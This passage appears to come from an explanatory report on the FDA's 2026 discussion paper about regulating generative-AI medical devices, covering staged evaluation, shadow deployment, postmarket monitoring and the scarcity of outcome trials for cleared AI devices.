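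The FDA (2026) issued another discussion paper on 18 August 2026, on devices that use generative AI. It would not cover an ordinary tumour classifier, but it deals with the same gap between lab tests and use. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two proposed stages of evaluation, benchmarking outside the clinic and then confirmation under real or clinically representative conditions. The second stage could include shadow deployment, where a device typically runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The FDA paper isn't guidance either, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

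Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before these devices reach the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could work if the monitoring includes regular labelled samples, but drift alarms alone would not make up for the missing premarket evidence. Studies of devices already on the market are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025.
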